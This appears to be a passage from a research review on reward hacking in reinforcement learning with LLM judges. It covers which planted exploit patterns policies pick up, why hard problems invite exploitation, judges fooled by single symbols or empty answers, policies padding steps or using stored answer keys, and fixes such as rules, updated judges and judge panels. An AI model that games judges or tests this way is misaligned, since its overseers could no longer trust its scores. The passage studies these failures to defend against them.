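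Six further runs tested the product more directly by planting only two patterns at a time. In one run, the first pattern appeared in 2.1% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second appeared in only 0.6%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and the policy exploited the more common pattern first. In another run, the policy exploited a pattern in 1.4% of answers with 90% acceptance before one in 1.9% of answers with 30% acceptance. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

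The score also roughly predicts when exploitation starts, since doubling the exposure about halves the number of steps before it does. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, so the pattern in the example above, at 1.5, would probably have stayed rare for 300 steps.

A pattern with low exposure at the start can still spread later. Once most answers in a group use one exploit, another pattern can gain if the judge accepts it more often than the first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure started between 0.9 and 1.5.

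### Why exploitation began on hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern, even with an exposure of 9.4. The judges were no stricter on these easier problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets.

GRPO explains much of the difference, because an accepted answer is worth more when the others in its group fail. Suppose that a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, giving each of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The advantage of an accepted answer is

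√(7(1 - q) / (8q))

If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the judge accepts one empty answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts the empty answer and five honest ones out of eight answers to an easy problem, the empty answer's advantage is only 0.54. (The formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.) In the actual runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

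A policy also has less to gain from exploiting the judge on easy problems, because the judge accepts more of its ordinary answers. If the judge accepts two thirds of those answers, an exploit it accepts 60% of the time gets a below-average reward, and training makes that exploit rarer.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. They didn't train policies this way. Their hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for some of the gap.

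Developers often remove easy prompts because a policy learns little from them, but a judge's errors matter most on the prompts that remain.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

One of the judges was fine-tuned from another to check answers, so the two can be compared closely. The table also includes xVerify, a small verifier that outputs a verdict without explaining it. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half of them correct.

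| Judge | Accuracy | Accepts a single symbol | Accepts an opener with no reasoning | Hard-problem runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, tuned from it | 0.979 | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | 0 of 3 |

After fine-tuning, the judge was better at grading ordinary answers but much worse at rejecting empty ones. The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because almost none of the policy's ordinary answers are empty. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because the fine-tuned judge also used a different prompt, which included the question and asked for a step-by-step explanation.

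*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the source of most of these patterns, also found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than fixed rules on existing answers but easier to exploit in training. Discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer without writing about it, were substantially more robust than generative ones in both settings. This counts against the claim that a written critique makes a reward harder to exploit, at least for short answers that a judge can compare with a reference. The verifiers also differ in training and starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing.

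In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), monitors with higher validation accuracy led to less reward hacking on coding tasks. However, policies trained with realistic monitors performed worse than the trend for idealised monitors would predict.

A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol as the answer on 84.7% of the problems that Lyu and colleagues tried. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of them.

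The exposure results cover only one small policy, planted patterns, and answers with a known reference. A developer can compute exposure only for patterns already on a list. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy itself invented the fake evaluations that fooled gpt-oss-120b. These probably took at least 700 steps to emerge, more than twice the length of the runs that measured exposure.

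### Blocking known exploits

The simplest repair for a known exploit is a rule against it. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward to any solution that contained more than one final answer or continued after the final answer. The rule stopped the policy from appending a second problem, and training then produced real gains on six sets of maths problems with known answers.

| Reward | Average accuracy of the policy (%) |
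|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 43.9 |
| Judge that marks each step | 44.1 |
| Judge that marks each step and gives reasons | 47.4 |

This is some of the better evidence for written critiques in policy training, because the judges can't distort the exam results. The judge that gave reasons produced the better policy, even though it was slightly worse at locating errors in a separate test (an F1 score of 65.7, compared with 67.5). But as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judge that wrote more had also received more information. It had learned from reasons written by a 32-billion-parameter model, while the other judge saw only that model's marks.

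The rule blocked only the exploit it was written for. When Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of steps marked correct, the policy began to split its work into trivial steps. Suppose a wrong solution has four correct steps and one error. The step score adds 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 to its reward. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises this to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 without fixing the error. In one published example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. Another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

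Lyu and colleagues measured what happens after such a patch by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had originally exploited a different pattern, and it exploited that one again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

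Developers can also train the judge to reject degenerate answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges trained for this, called Master-RMs, wrongly accepted answers using ten known patterns close to 0% of the time. This training covers many patterns without a separate rule for each. But a low error rate on known patterns doesn't show how the judge will handle patterns a policy discovers later.

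Rewriting the judge's instructions seems to be less reliable. Wahi tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 code collections closer to reference scores, most of which came from another model calibrated on human ratings. Four rewrites of the instructions lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Then asking for the reasons before the score, with the criteria unchanged, raised it to 51.9%. The judge matched five more collections than with the previous version and three more than with the original, but each version was run only once, so chance could account for much of the gain. The result also concerns only accuracy and doesn't show how the judge would hold up in training.

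Wahi recommends planting test cases that no honest answer can pass, to catch exploits nobody has anticipated. A perfect score then indicates cheating. One such case, included by accident, exposed agents that had found stored answer keys and scored 100% on a contract test. Without access to the keys, they scored 68.1%. A planted case only detects exploits that also work on that case.

### Updating the judge during training

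Another repair is to keep training the judge along with the policy, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2's critic. *Cooper* (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one that it kept updating. With the fixed model, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to almost 1. With the updated model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy finished at 58.05%.

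Updating prevented the collapse but hardly raised the best result, since the policy had already reached 58% with the fixed model. A developer with a reliable test could have stopped the fixed-model run early and done about as well. Updating is more useful when no such test exists, but it is then also harder to know what to teach the judge.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that outside human preference data remains necessary. Rahman and colleagues tested one such reward, given to a policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions. After about 150 steps, the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. RLAC uses an outside validator to guard against this.

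*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes updating the judge's rules instead of its weights. During training, a separate language model reads the policy's answers, focusing on the ones that training is reinforcing, and writes a penalty for each suspicious pattern. A judge then checks new answers against these penalties. This could catch exploits that no developer foresaw. However, it still relies on one model to recognise an exploit and another to apply the penalty, and a judge that overrates an answer might also fail to see that a penalty applies to it.

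### Panels of judges

Salimi and colleagues replaced their single judge with a panel. Two "analysts" break the proposed idea and the published one into technical parts and challenge each other's comparison. An "evaluator" then reads the debate and decides whether to give the reward. The researchers tested many versions on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled.

| Judge | Accepted ideas that were sound (precision) | Sound ideas accepted (recall) | Overall accuracy |
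|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 85% | 49% | 82% |
| One analyst and an evaluator's role combined | 91% | – | – |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% | 78% |

In the version in the middle row, a single analyst worked alone.

Salimi and colleagues accepted lower recall to avoid rewarding bad ideas, on the view that a wrongly rewarded answer does more harm in training than a good one that goes unrewarded. The panel's perfect precision is uncertain because it rests on few acceptances. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were sound and that the panel accepted about 17 of them, so the true share of bad ideas among those it accepts could still be as high as 16%. Salimi and colleagues also chose this version using the same 177 ideas, which favours whichever version happened to do well on them. Panels with two, four or six analysts made no false acceptances,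 but a panel with three did, which suggests that luck played some part.

Salimi and colleagues trained a policy with the panel, and experts rated its ideas more novel and effective than the starting model's. But the trained policy chose the best of ten ideas for each question, while the starting model wrote only one. The researchers also didn't report a matching policy trained with the single judge, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the panel reduced reward hacking.

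Every panel member was a copy of gpt-oss-120b, the model that the fake evaluations had fooled. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, partly because the models share errors. Using different models may not be enough, since most errors by the 27 judges in OSReward were of one kind, accepting an unfinished task.

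The same work also found that the reward errors that generalise are structured false negatives, in which a judge keeps rejecting the same kind of right answer. A panel with low recall, such as one that rejects 70% of sound ideas, could therefore teach a policy to avoid whole types of good idea, and a precision score would not show this.
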